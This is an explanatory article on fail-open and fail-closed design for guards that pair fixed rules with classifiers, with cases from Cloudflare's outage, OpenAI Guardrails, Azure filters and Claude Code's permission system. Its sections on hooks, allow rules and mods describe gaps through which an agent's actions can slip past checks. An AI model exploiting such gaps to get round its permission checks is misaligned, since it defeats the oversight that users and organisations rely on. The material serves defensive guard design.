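# Fail-open and fail-closed design for guards that combine fixed rules with learned classifiers

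## What a combined guard is, and what failing open and failing closed mean

A guard is a mechanism that decides whether an action, a message or a request goes ahead. Examples include spam filters, firewalls and the permission systems of AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by running commands and calling other software). Saltzer and Schroeder's classic 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured a wall around every object worth protecting, with a door where a guard checks each visitor's authority.

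A guard checks an input and either allows or blocks it. The simplest guards compare a name with a list, but many now combine a rule engine with a classifier. The rule engine applies fixed, written conditions, such as "allow any command that only reads a file", and gives the same answer to the same input. The classifier is a model trained on examples that estimates whether an input is harmful, as when a mail filter scores a new message as 97% likely to be spam. Either component can return a verdict, meaning a usable answer of allow or block. Anything else counts as no verdict, such as an error, a reply that comes after the deadline, or three paragraphs of prose where the program expected a single word. When a component gives no verdict, a guard that fails open lets the input through, and one that fails closed blocks it.

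Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working guard of this kind for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, are on a fixed list and run without further checks, as does anything the user has chosen to always allow. File edits inside the project folder also pass, because a developer can review them later in version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands.

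### What rules and classifiers do well and badly

Rules are fast, need almost no compute, and are easy to inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because a flaw that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use. Normal users do not try improper paths, so someone has to find the flaw by reading the mechanism line by line. People can read a page of rules this way, but not a trained classifier.

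Fixed rules cover only the cases their author thought of. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, the software drops any of the user's rules that would give blanket permission to run arbitrary code, but Anthropic concedes that its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete. Rules also match the form of a command more easily than its effect, so a rule that names a delete command won't catch a script that performs the same deletion.

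A classifier can use context to judge an input that nobody foresaw. If a user types "clean up old branches", whether the agent may delete branches on a shared server depends on what the user meant, which a list of forbidden commands can't determine. But classifiers can also misread context. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had recognised the dangerous operation but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. A flat rule against force-pushing (overwriting a project's shared history) would presumably have stopped some of those actions, but it would also have blocked force-pushes that users had explicitly requested.

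There is a good case for using both rules and classifiers, but designers also have to assess how they work together. Under one of the principles in *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a security engineering guide from the US standards agency NIST, designers must assess a combination as a single element, because they cannot infer its trustworthiness from that of its parts or even assume that it is as trustworthy as the weakest part. For example, a guard with a sound rule engine and a sound classifier is still a poor guard if the code joining them treats a crash as "not harmful".

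A guard's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks, so a guard that blocks 4 of 1,000 harmless inputs has a rate of 0.4%. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it lets through, so a guard that misses 17 of 100 harmful inputs has a rate of 17%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful, such as 0.1% when 1 input in 1,000 is harmful. These rates are easy to confuse because their denominators differ. If the false positive rate is 0.4%, the share of blocked inputs that are harmless can be much higher than 0.4%, since that share also depends on the base rate.

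These numbers also don't cover calls on which a classifier returns nothing usable. A guard could let harmful actions through whenever the network is slow, even if its classifier scored perfectly on a test set.

### Default, failure and disagreement

Suppose an agent asks to delete a branch on a shared server, and no rule mentions such deletions. Default permit lets the deletion go ahead, while default deny blocks it, along with anything else that no rule explicitly allows. A combined guard can instead pass the unmatched request to its classifier, as Claude Code does. Such a guard is not default deny in the strict sense, because it can let an action run that no rule allows.

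Now suppose the classifier receives the request and times out. The default sent the request to the classifier, but it doesn't specify what to do when no answer comes back. The designer has to decide separately whether the guard should fail open or fail closed.

Suppose the classifier returns "block" for a command, but a rule the user wrote allows every command of that type. The two verdicts conflict even though both components worked and the command matched a rule. The guard therefore needs a precedence order, which is a fixed ranking that determines which verdict applies.

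A designer can answer these questions in any combination, though they are easy to confuse, partly because the cautious answer to each is "block". A firewall can refuse every address that is not on its list and still pass traffic uninspected when the inspection component behind it crashes, which combines default deny with failing open. A mail filter can accept any message that no rule prohibits and still hold messages back while its virus scanner is down, which combines default permit with failing closed. The main worry is probably a guard that ends up with the firewall's combination by accident. If the program only checks whether the classifier has flagged the input, a crashed classifier flags nothing and the input goes through, even though the designer may sincerely believe that the guard is default deny.

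### The principle of fail-safe defaults

The usual argument for blocking comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of these, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credited it to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the mechanism denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which access is allowed.

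They preferred mechanisms that grant permission to ones that list exclusions because mistakes in the first kind are easier to notice. Designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought and make mistakes. A mistake in granting permission tends to shut out someone who should have been let in, so people quickly notice, report and fix it. If the mechanism lists exclusions instead, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, and in normal use nobody may notice. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the principle to the inner workings of a mechanism as well as to its outward behaviour.

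Strictly, this argument is about the default, but it extends fairly naturally to a component that returns no verdict, since a guard that fails closed draws complaints and one that fails open does not. NIST makes this extension explicit in a principle it calls protective failure, under which a system keeps its protective state during errors, faults, failures and successful attacks, and while recovering from them.

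The argument depends on two conditions, though, that a modern guard may not meet. The first is that somebody notices the refusal. Claude Code returns a blocked action to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so the user may never learn that the block was a mistake. When a program receives the refusals, the designer has to arrange for a person to see them.

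The other condition is that refusal does no harm. In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci argues that the 1975 principle rests on the tacit assumption that people use the system to get information. If Alice's request for more access fails, she still has the information she had before, and nothing bad has happened. When software controls physical things, a refusal can leave a heater off or a pilot without control. Massacci's example is an apartment heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. A flood of hostile traffic cut its controllers off from their home server, they rebooted repeatedly to try to reconnect, and the heating shut down until someone disconnected them by hand. The outcome could have been worse if the software had also refused manual access.

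Massacci's objection seems right, and Saltzer and Schroeder left room for it. They wrote that their principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings", so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review. But the objection does not settle whether to fail open or closed. Massacci points out that a US government catalogue of security measures for control systems requires organisations to choose one but doesn't explain how.

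### Why "fail-safe" is a bad name for either choice

A fail-safe mechanism in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense refuses access when it fails, whereas a fail-safe door lock opens. NIH's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin for research buildings, gives the standard definitions, under which a fail-safe electric lock is unlocked when it has no power and a fail-secure one is locked. Fail-safe locks are typically used on stairwell doors. According to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs Fail Secure* (2012), a page since updated for newer building codes, the 2024 International Building Code requires electrified locks on stairwell doors to unlock on a fire alarm, a power failure, or a signal from emergency personnel, so that people on the stairs can get back onto a floor and look for another exit.

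NIH notes that an electric strike (the powered catch in the door frame) on a fire-rated door must be fail secure, so fire doors are a poor example of failing open, though people often use them as one. To keep people safe, the same door has to stay latched against fire and smoke and still let people out by the inside handle. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a review of the 1975 list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with an emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter but insiders may leave through in an emergency.

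Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives "fail-safe" two definitions. In one, it is a synonym for "fail-secure" and means that the system stays secure even if the failure damages something. In the other, it means that the system prevents damage to property and life even if the failure compromises security. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and tells authors not to use the term without defining it.

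Not everyone follows this advice. In OpenAI's *Quickstart* for Guardrails, a library that adds safety checks to AI applications, the default setting is called "Fail-Safe Mode", and it lets a request continue when a check fails to run. A security engineer who learned the term from Saltzer and Schroeder would expect the reverse. "Fail open" and "fail closed" sound less reassuring, but they describe what happens to the input, not whether the result is safe.

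### How security catalogues classify failing open

Security catalogues treat failing open as a defect. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities in software and hardware. MITRE's *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers products whose design makes them respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than other available options. According to MITRE, designers typically do this to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. One example is a network switch that starts sending traffic to every connected machine, including an eavesdropper's, when its address table overflows.

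The entry sits under two broader headings, violation of secure design principles and improper handling of exceptional conditions. Both fit, since some guards fail open by design and others because nobody thought about the error. In its definition, MITRE compares the available states by security alone, without considering the harm that blocking would have done, so a deliberate and well-argued choice to fail open could still match the description.

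The OWASP Top Ten, a widely used ranking of web application risks from a non-profit security foundation, also covers this flaw in its 2025 edition. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses under the tenth category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", including CWE-636. Most of the others are more ordinary mistakes, such as an unchecked return value, an uncaught exception, or a missing default case in a list of conditions, which can make a program fail open without anyone having chosen it. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* summarises the remedy as secure handling of exceptions, error messages that reveal nothing sensitive, and systems that fail closed.

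### A running example

To compare the choices, we can use a hypothetical company whose rule engine handles the plainly harmless actions its AI agents attempt and sends 100,000 others to the classifier each day.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reaching the classifier each day | 100,000 | illustrative |
| Harmful actions among them | 100 (base rate 0.1%) | illustrative |
| Harmless actions among them | 99,900 | follows from the above |
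| False positive rate | 0.4% | Anthropic's measurement |
| False negative rate | 17% | Anthropic's measurement |
| Calls with no verdict | 0.5%, or 500 a day | illustrative |

The volumes and the share of calls with no verdict are round figures, chosen to simplify the arithmetic. The two error rates come from Anthropic's published tests of the Claude Code classifier. They apply to the 99,500 calls a day on which the classifier returns a verdict.

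The example also assumes that the 500 failed calls are spread evenly, so that harmful actions are as common among them as among the rest, at one in a thousand. Real failures are unlikely to be spread this evenly. Very long or malformed inputs may cause more timeouts and errors than ordinary ones, and if the guard fails open, an attacker has a reason to send them.

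## List everything each component can return

In the running example, 500 calls a day end with no verdict, but these failures have little in common. A timeout is usually caused by a slow server and reveals little about the input, whereas a refusal by another company's safety filter is fairly good evidence that the input is harmful. To treat these cases differently, a designer first has to list them all, for both the rule engine and the classifier.

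### The outcomes

| Outcome | How it can arise | What careless code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The component judges the input harmless | Allows the input |
| Block | The component judges the input harmful | Blocks the input |
| Low confidence | The score falls close to the threshold | Allows or blocks, as if the score were decisive |
| Timeout | The reply misses the deadline | Allows, because nothing flagged the input |
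| Error | The component crashes or loses its connection | Allows, for the same reason |
| Unreadable output | The reply is prose, or JSON that breaks off halfway | Depends on the parser |
| Refusal by another safety layer | A provider's own filter rejects the text that the classifier has to judge | Treats it as an ordinary error |
| Input too large to scan | The component rejects the input or reads only part of it | Applies a partial verdict to the whole |
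| Default number | The code fills in a zero when the model has not run | Treats the zero as a real score |

A rule engine has fewer ways to fail than a classifier, but a broken rule is hard to notice because it looks like a rule that did not match. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* covers hooks, which are scripts or other checks that Claude Code runs at set points, such as just before the agent uses a tool. A hook can have a pattern that specifies which tools it applies to. A user might write `mcp__memory` to cover every tool on a server called "memory", but that hook never runs because Claude Code compares the pattern with whole tool names, and no tool has that name. The correct pattern is `mcp__memory__.*`. The result of the mistake is "no match", the same as for a hook that had nothing to check.

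Rules also receive inputs they can't parse. For example, one shell command can contain another. When Claude Code can't determine which commands a line would run, it runs the hook regardless of the pattern, so the line still gets checked.

Code that compares a score with a single threshold tends to lose the difference between a low-confidence flag and no flag. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. It returns a flag, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. If it flags a conversation with a confidence of 0.65, the caller gets the same "not triggered" result as for a conversation it didn't flag, unless the caller also reads the score. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, has a guard component with a separate review threshold and a setting for how to handle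 text that is suspicious but not enough to block.

A middle band like this works only if the scores are informative. In OpenAI's benchmark, the default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught none of the jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while the larger gpt-4.1 caught nearly all of them. Most likely, the smaller model gives its very highest scores to more than 1% of harmless conversations. If so, no threshold would let it catch jailbreaks at that false positive rate.

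The number of timeouts depends on the deadline as much as on the classifier. In the same tests, gpt-4.1-mini finished half of its calls within 1.5 seconds and 95% within 2.1 seconds. With a two-second deadline, a little over 5% of calls would end with no verdict, or more than 5,000 a day at the example's volume. The median call to gpt-5 took 7.4 seconds, so most of its calls would time out with a five-second deadline.

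A classifier that runs on a hosted language model is also subject to the host's safety filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a filter in Azure OpenAI, the company's hosted service for OpenAI models. The filter checks the prompt and the reply. A classifier's prompt contains the text it has to judge, so harmful text can lead Azure to reject the prompt with HTTP status 400, the general code for a bad request. An error handler that treats every 400 as a technical fault discards evidence about the input. If the filter flags the classifier's reply instead, Azure returns status 200, the code for success, with no content or occasionally with part of the reply.

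Some components handle oversized inputs by reading only part of them. OpenAI's jailbreak classifier reads at most ten turns of a conversation by default, so its verdict on a 40-turn conversation is based on a quarter of the turns. A designer may well accept this limit, but the result should record how much the classifier read.

Code can also invert the meaning of a valid result. In NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, one parser treats `True` from a function called `is_content_safe` as meaning that the content is unsafe, while another returns `True` for safe content. Named values such as `allow` and `block` are much harder to invert by accident.

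### Why "no verdict" needs its own value

A function that returns only true or false cannot represent most of the results in this table. Whoever writes its error handler has to pick one of the two, often without realising that the choice sets a security policy.

The choice also distorts the guard's statistics. With the example's error rates, the classifier blocks about 480 actions a day, roughly 400 harmless and 80 harmful, and gives no verdict on another 500. Recording those 500 as blocks roughly doubles the apparent number of blocks. If the code records them as allows, they can't be distinguished from some 99,000 others, and a day when the classifier never ran looks like a day when nobody tried anything harmful.

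In a question on Microsoft's support forum, Klymok (2025) reported setting up a content filter for an AI agent, trying to trigger every category, and getting ordinary replies each time. Whatever the cause, users can't tell from such replies alone whether a filter found nothing or was off, misconfigured or down.

OpenAI's *Types* documents a partial solution in the Guardrails library. Each check returns an object with separate fields for whether the check triggered, whether it failed to run, and the original exception. The class raises an error if someone marks a check as failed without attaching the exception. But the first field must be true or false, and the library sets it to false when a check fails to run, so a caller who reads only that field mistakes the failure for a clean result. Mend's *Error handling* describes a library with the same arrangement, which leaves callers to inspect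 the failure field if they need to react.

A safer type leaves no such field to misread. In this Python sketch, a component returns either a verdict or a `NoVerdict` object that records the cause:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from enum import Enum

class Verdict(Enum):
    ALLOW = "allow"
    BLOCK = "block"

class Cause(Enum):
    LOW_CONFIDENCE = "low confidence"
    TIMEOUT = "timeout"
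    ERROR = "error"
    UNREADABLE = "unreadable output"
    REFUSED = "refused by another safety layer"
    TOO_LARGE = "input too large to scan"

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class NoVerdict:
    cause: Cause

Result = Verdict | NoVerdict

def read_reply(reply: str) -> Result:
    match reply.strip().lower():
        case "allow":
            return Verdict.ALLOW
        case "block":
            return Verdict.BLOCK
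        case _:
            return NoVerdict(Cause.UNREADABLE)

def let_through(result: Result, policy: dict[Cause, bool]) -> bool:
    if isinstance(result, NoVerdict):
        return policy[result.cause]
    return result is Verdict.ALLOW
```

The parser accepts exactly two words and treats everything else, including an empty reply, as unreadable. The failure policy is in one table, where a reviewer can read the entry for each cause. If somebody adds a cause and forgets its entry, the lookup raises an exception instead of silently allowing the input. The table has no entry for a default number because the code should never produce one. A scoring function that has no score should return a `NoVerdict`, not a zero.

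Python treats all of these objects as true in a bare `if result:`, so that test would let everything through, even when the result is a block. Callers have to use `let_through` or compare with `Verdict.ALLOW`.

A separate value for "no verdict" is useful even if the guard blocks the action either way. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's hook can respond to a denied action by telling the agent that it may try again. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores this permission when the classifier produced no verdict. The software could not distinguish the two kinds of denial if it stored both as "block".

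A call to Google's *Guardrails API* returns either an error or, for each policy, a score and a violation result, so failures are separate from policy results. In Google's sample program, the branch for an error contains only the comment "Handle error". That branch is the right place to decide whether to fail open or closed, but a developer who copies the sample unchanged has not made that decision.

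### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare relays web traffic for its customers' sites through its own network, where a program called a proxy applies security checks to each request. One of these checks, Bot Management, uses a classifier to score whether a request comes from a person or a program, and a low score means it is probably a bot. Customers write rules that use the score, such as "block anything below 30", so the guard combines Cloudflare's classifier with the customer's rules.

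The classifier reads a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to make a prediction. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the company sent each new version to every machine on its network so that the classifier could keep up with new bots.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by table name without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned the duplicate columns from the underlying tables, which more than doubled the number of rows.

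The proxy set aside memory in advance for at most 200 features, which had seemed ample because the classifier used about 60. The new file went over the limit. (Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must in fact have more than tripled.)

Cloudflare was moving customers from an older proxy to a newer one at the time, and the two reacted differently. In the newer proxy, the limit check worked and returned an error. The next piece of code called `unwrap`, a function in the Rust programming language that extracts a value from a result and crashes if the result is an error. So this code had a separate value for failure, as recommended in the sketch above, but the programmer had written it to crash on that value. Visitors to customers' sites got error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on outside monitoring, reports that the first failures came at about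 11:30 and occurred when the bot management feature tried to evaluate a request.

The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers' rules against bots matched ordinary visitors. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

The fault was hard to diagnose because the whole network kept recovering and then failing again. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each five-minute run produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the cluster handled the query. The team at first suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down as well. At 13:05 the team moved two internal services back to an earlier version of the proxy, where the same fault did less damage. At 14:24 they stopped the release of new feature files, and by 14:30 an older file had restored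 most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

One fault produced two failure behaviours, and apparently nobody had chosen either. Customers got one or the other depending on how far the migration had progressed. Cloudflare listed a review of failure modes across all the proxy's modules among its follow-up steps, and later adopted a fallback policy and staged configuration releases.

The crash effectively failed closed, since requests that depended on the module did not get through. The zero is harder to classify because it blocked people only because low scores mean bots on Cloudflare's scale. If high scores had meant bots, the same zero would have let every bot through. Whether a default score fails open or closed depends on the direction of the scale, and the programmer who chose the default may never have seen the customer's rule that uses it.

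Other Cloudflare products failed differently that day. The email security service kept delivering mail but detected spam less accurately because it had lost access to a source of sender reputations. The login service blocked most people who tried to sign in but did not interrupt existing sessions. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for organisations that had depended on Cloudflare, including what their "intentional fallback plan" would be next time.

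### Three documented defaults

Cloudflare's behaviour was an accident, but some vendors document what their guards do after a failure. Three widely available guards let the input through by default, though they report the failure in different places.

| System | Harmful input found | Check fails to run | Where the failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | Raises an exception, which blocks the request | Reports "not triggered" and continues | A separate field in the result |
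| Azure content filter | Rejects the prompt with status 400, or withholds the reply | Returns the unfiltered reply with status 200 | An error object inside the response |
| Claude Code hooks | Exit code 2 or a "deny" in JSON blocks the action | Lets the action proceed in most cases | A notice in the session transcript |

#### OpenAI Guardrails

When a check raises an exception, the library logs it and continues. Comments in OpenAI's *Runtime* describe this as treating errors "as safe". A developer can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to have the library pass the exception on instead.

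If the settings for a check don't fit the expected format, the library stops with an error before any check runs. But a misspelled model name, OpenAI's example of an execution failure, causes an error only when the check runs. With the default setting, the check can then fail on every request while the application appears to work normally.

The strict setting is better for anything important, although an exception blocks an input only if the surrounding program treats it as a block. *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a guide by the security vendor Arcjet to protecting an agent's tools, advises developers not to raise exceptions from a guard, because the agent framework may halt the whole run or its default error handler may swallow the exception. Arcjet's code returns an explicit rejection instead, and has a separate setting for what to do when it cannot evaluate a call.

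#### Azure's content filter

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response includes the success code, the model's full text, and an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object.

A program can easily miss that a reply was never filtered, because it has to check for an error rather than a missing approval. In Microsoft's examples, a reply that passes every filter carries no filtering details, so a program that searches for signs of harmful content finds none in either a clean reply or an unfiltered one. The finish reason doesn't help either, since Microsoft's example of an unfiltered reply has an ordinary value that also appears on clean replies.

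An application that needs to fail closed can hold back any reply that comes with the error object, if it has not yet shown the text to the user. When Azure streams a reply, sending it in pieces as the model writes it, some of the text may already be on the screen.

#### Claude Code hooks

A command hook in Claude Code reports its result partly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Exit code 0 means success, and if the hook also prints nothing, Claude Code's usual permission checks determine whether the action proceeds. Exit code 2 blocks the action. Most other failures let it proceed, including a missing script, a failed web request and invalid JSON.

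Exit code 1 is in this last group, even though Unix programs conventionally use it for failure. A policy script that follows the convention and uses `exit 1` for a forbidden command therefore doesn't block the command. Anthropic warns about this, and also tells users to watch for an error notice the first time they run a policy hook, because a hook with a mistyped path never runs.

A hook that times out before a tool call counts as an abstention. Claude Code discards its output and continues with the normal permission checks, so another rule or, in auto mode, the classifier may still block the call. The default time limit for a command hook is ten minutes, so a hook that hangs can delay the call for that long.

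Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run a command or call a web address. Timeouts, failed starts, web errors, invalid JSON and any exit code other than 0 or 2 then block the action. The setting has no effect on hooks that run in the background or fire when the agent is about to stop.

In Claude Code, a command hook that exits with 0 and prints plain text counts as a success, even with `onFailure` set to `"block"`. If a script prints a correct JSON "deny" but the user's shell adds a greeting on the line above, Claude Code reads the mixture as plain text, finds no decision, and carries on. Exit code 2 is safer for a simple block because it works whatever the script prints.

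A hook's default failure behavior can depend on what other software is installed. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, a program for running Unix-style scripts, some command hooks with no `onFailure` setting block the action when they fail. If the user later installs Git for Windows and Claude Code finds Git Bash, the same hooks start to fail open. Setting `onFailure` explicitly removes this dependence, so it is worth setting even where the current default is right.

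## Set the order in which rules and the classifier decide

Once each component reports its result clearly, the guard needs an order of precedence for conflicting results. For example, a user's rule might allow any command that begins with `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared server, while the classifier blocks a particular push because the files contain a password. Designers of access-control systems worked out the main ways to settle such conflicts years before guards used language models.

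### Four ways to combine answers

The usual reference is XACML 3.0, a standard language for access policies from the industry consortium OASIS, which calls each method a combining algorithm. Under deny overrides, a single deny outweighs any number of allows. Permit overrides does the opposite. Under first match wins, which XACML calls "first-applicable", the guard checks the rules in order, and the first that applies determines the result, as in most firewalls. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further and no longer depends on XML, keeps all three.

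Mail filters typically use a fourth method, weighted scoring, which adds up points from every check and compares the total with a threshold. No single check is decisive, so a confident classifier can override a rule. For example, if a rule adds 5 points and the classifier subtracts 3 because the message looks harmless, the total of 2 is below a threshold of 4, so the filter lets the message through.

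Under deny overrides, the order of the rules doesn't affect the result. Amazon Web Services combines access policies this way, and its *Evaluation logic* lists as a basic rule that the order of evaluation "is not important". Under first match wins, moving an allow rule above a deny rule can let through requests the deny rule was meant to block, which is a real risk when several teams edit the same list. Under deny overrides, order still affects how much time and computation a decision takes. One deny decides the outcome, so it makes sense to run the fast rules before the slow classifier.

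XACML also has two algorithms that always return either permit or deny, and their names are easy to misread. Deny-unless-permit blocks an action when every component fails, but a permit overrides a deny, so the classifier can allow an action that a rule denies. Permit-unless-deny blocks an action if any component denies it, but treats errors as permits, so an action goes ahead if no rule matches and the classifier has crashed. A designer who wants both denies and failures to block actions needs deny-overrides, plus an instruction to block whenever the result is undecided.

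### The twelve cases

An XACML rule can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if it doesn't match the request, or Indeterminate if an error prevents an answer. These four results correspond closely to the rule engine's four outcomes. A classifier that returns no verdict also counts as Indeterminate.

The table combines the rule engine's four outcomes with the classifier's three. It assumes the rule engine comes first and that an error in it could have hidden either a deny or an allow. "Undecided" means the method produces no answer, so the guard has to fail open or closed. The methods differ in the bold cells, which list the result under "deny overrides" and then the result under "first match wins".

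| Rule engine | Classifier: allow | Classifier: block | Classifier: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Block | Block | Block |
| Allow | Allow | **Block / Allow** | **Undecided / Allow** |
| No match | Allow | Block | Undecided |
| Error | Undecided | **Block / Undecided** | Undecided |

Two of the three differences are in the "allow" row. Under first match wins, the guard never runs the classifier after a rule allows an action, so neither a classifier block nor an outage can affect that action. The third difference arises because XACML's first-applicable algorithm stops at the first error. A rule that produces an error therefore keeps the classifier from blocking the action, whereas under deny overrides the classifier's block still counts.

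Under deny overrides, the rows for "allow" and "no match" are identical. If the classifier checks every action and its block is final, an allow rule has no effect. Allow rules save time and prevent false positives only if they let actions skip the classifier, but skipping it also makes these rules dangerous.

XACML refines the error row by recording what the failed rule could have returned. "Indeterminate{D}" means that it could have denied but not permitted, "Indeterminate{P}" the reverse, and "Indeterminate{DP}" that it could have done either. Under deny overrides, if an allow rule crashes and the classifier allows the action, the result is a permit, because the crashed rule could not have denied it. If a deny rule crashes instead, the result is undecided. A guard that tracks which kind of rule failed can therefore keep working through some errors without becoming less strict. This doesn't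 help when the classifier fails, because it could have returned either verdict.

In XACML, a separate program enforces the decision. A deny-biased version blocks everything except a clear permit, and a permit-biased version allows everything except a clear deny. The standard leaves the basic version's behaviour on an Indeterminate result "undefined". With deny bias, both methods block when the rule engine fails and the classifier blocks, so they no longer differ in that case. With permit bias, both methods allow an action when a rule allows it and the classifier returns nothing. When a rule allows an action and the classifier blocks it, the two methods still differ under either bias.

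### Explicit and implicit denies in AWS

AWS combines deny overrides with default deny. According to AWS (2025), its code gathers every policy that applies to a request and first looks for a Deny statement, and a single one ends the evaluation. If there is none, the request still needs an Allow and usually has to pass several layers, such as organisation-wide limits and the policies attached to the individual user. The account's root user, who has full access, is exempt from the default.

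AWS calls a matching Deny statement an explicit deny, and the absence of any matching Allow an implicit deny. Adding an Allow later can override only an implicit deny. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives the example of a policy that lets a user view account settings and explicitly denies any action whose name ends in "Report". The user also can't create policies, because no statement allows it, but an administrator could permit that by adding an Allow. If the administrator added an Allow for generating credential reports, the request would still fail because the explicit deny would still apply.

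A combined guard should distinguish "a rule denied this" from "no rule matched", because otherwise it can't determine which actions to pass to the classifier.

### Claude Code's decision order

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's auto mode applies explicit rules first, then automatically approves reads and in-project edits, and finally uses the classifier. The first step that matches decides the outcome.

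Claude Code applies explicit deny rules first, then ask rules (which make it check with the user), then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. In an example from Anthropic, a rule that denies every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows that command. Claude Code therefore uses "deny overrides" among the rules and "first match wins" between the rules and the classifier. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

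Allow rules have exceptions. Writes to protected locations, such as the folder that holds a project's Claude Code settings, go to the classifier even if a rule allows them. So does a command that includes its own list of websites to contact, because the rule covers only the command, not the sites. No allow rule can approve a recognised command to delete something critical, such as the user's entire home folder.

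Claude Code also matches allow rules more strictly than deny rules. When one line contains several shell commands, each command has to be read-only or covered by an allow rule for the line to be approved, but a single match with a deny rule blocks it. If a path is a link to another file, an allow rule has to match both the link and the file, while a deny rule has to match only one of them. If Claude Code can't split a malformed line into its commands, an allow rule for one of those commands doesn't approve the line. An error in checking an allow rule therefore counts as "no match", and the action normally moves on to the classifier. Other guards could easily copy this approach, since it needs no model.

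Claude Code's deny rules have a documented gap. Unless the machine has centrally managed settings or the user is logged in with a Team or Enterprise account, a mod (an extension the user installs) can approve a call that a deny rule would block. A hook can't do this, because Claude Code checks deny and ask rules whatever the hook returns. Designers who write down a precedence order should include every plug-in that can approve a call.

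### Why Claude Code suspends broad allow rules

A rule such as `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts the Python interpreter. Python can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so the rule permits practically anything the agent can write in Python. If the first matching rule decided, the classifier would never see those commands, so Claude Code suspends the rule in auto mode and restores it afterwards. It also suspends blanket permission to use the shell, run scripts through a package manager, or start further agents. A narrow rule that allows only `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, stays in force.

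Broad rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. These are presumably shares of all active users, which would mean that about 97% of the people with a shell rule had a broad one. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

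Probably few of these users had considered every possible Python command and judged them all safe. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. A rule written to stop the prompts is weak evidence that the next command is harmless. The classifier's decision is based on better evidence, the command itself.

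Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let a destructive argument through if its author didn't anticipate a particular option or script. The `classifyAllShell` setting suspends every shell allow rule in auto mode, so the classifier reviews nearly all shell commands that no other rule has already stopped. This delays each command it reviews and probably produces more false positives. In the running example, suppose the rule engine allows 400,000 plainly harmless actions a day before they reach the classifier. If the classifier reviewed those as well and its false positive rate stayed at 0.4%, it would block 1,600 harmless actions a day on top of the 400 or so it already blocks. The real increase would probably be smaller, since plainly harmless actions are easier to judge.

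### Hard denies and boundaries stated in conversation

Claude Code's classifier has its own order of precedence. Users and organisations can give it lists of rules in plain English, which the model reads along with the action. A hard deny blocks an action even if the user asked for it. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who needs to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

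A soft deny also blocks, but an entry on the classifier's own allow list or an explicit request for that exact action overrides it. "Force-push this branch" counts as an explicit request for a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A developer can therefore cancel an organisation's soft deny by adding an allow entry. An organisation that wants a firm prohibition has to use a hard deny or a deny rule in its centrally managed permission settings.

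A hard deny is less certain than a deny rule in the permission settings, because it takes effect only if the classifier recognises the action as one the hard deny covers. In a test with clearly dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89%, so some actions will presumably get past a hard deny too. A deny rule is a pattern that ordinary software matches before the classifier runs, and it blocks every command that fits.

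However, a deny rule's pattern may not match the same command with an extra option in the middle, and Anthropic cautions that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". For such a boundary, it recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach regardless of how the command is worded. An important prohibition warrants both a deny rule and a hard deny, because they miss different things.

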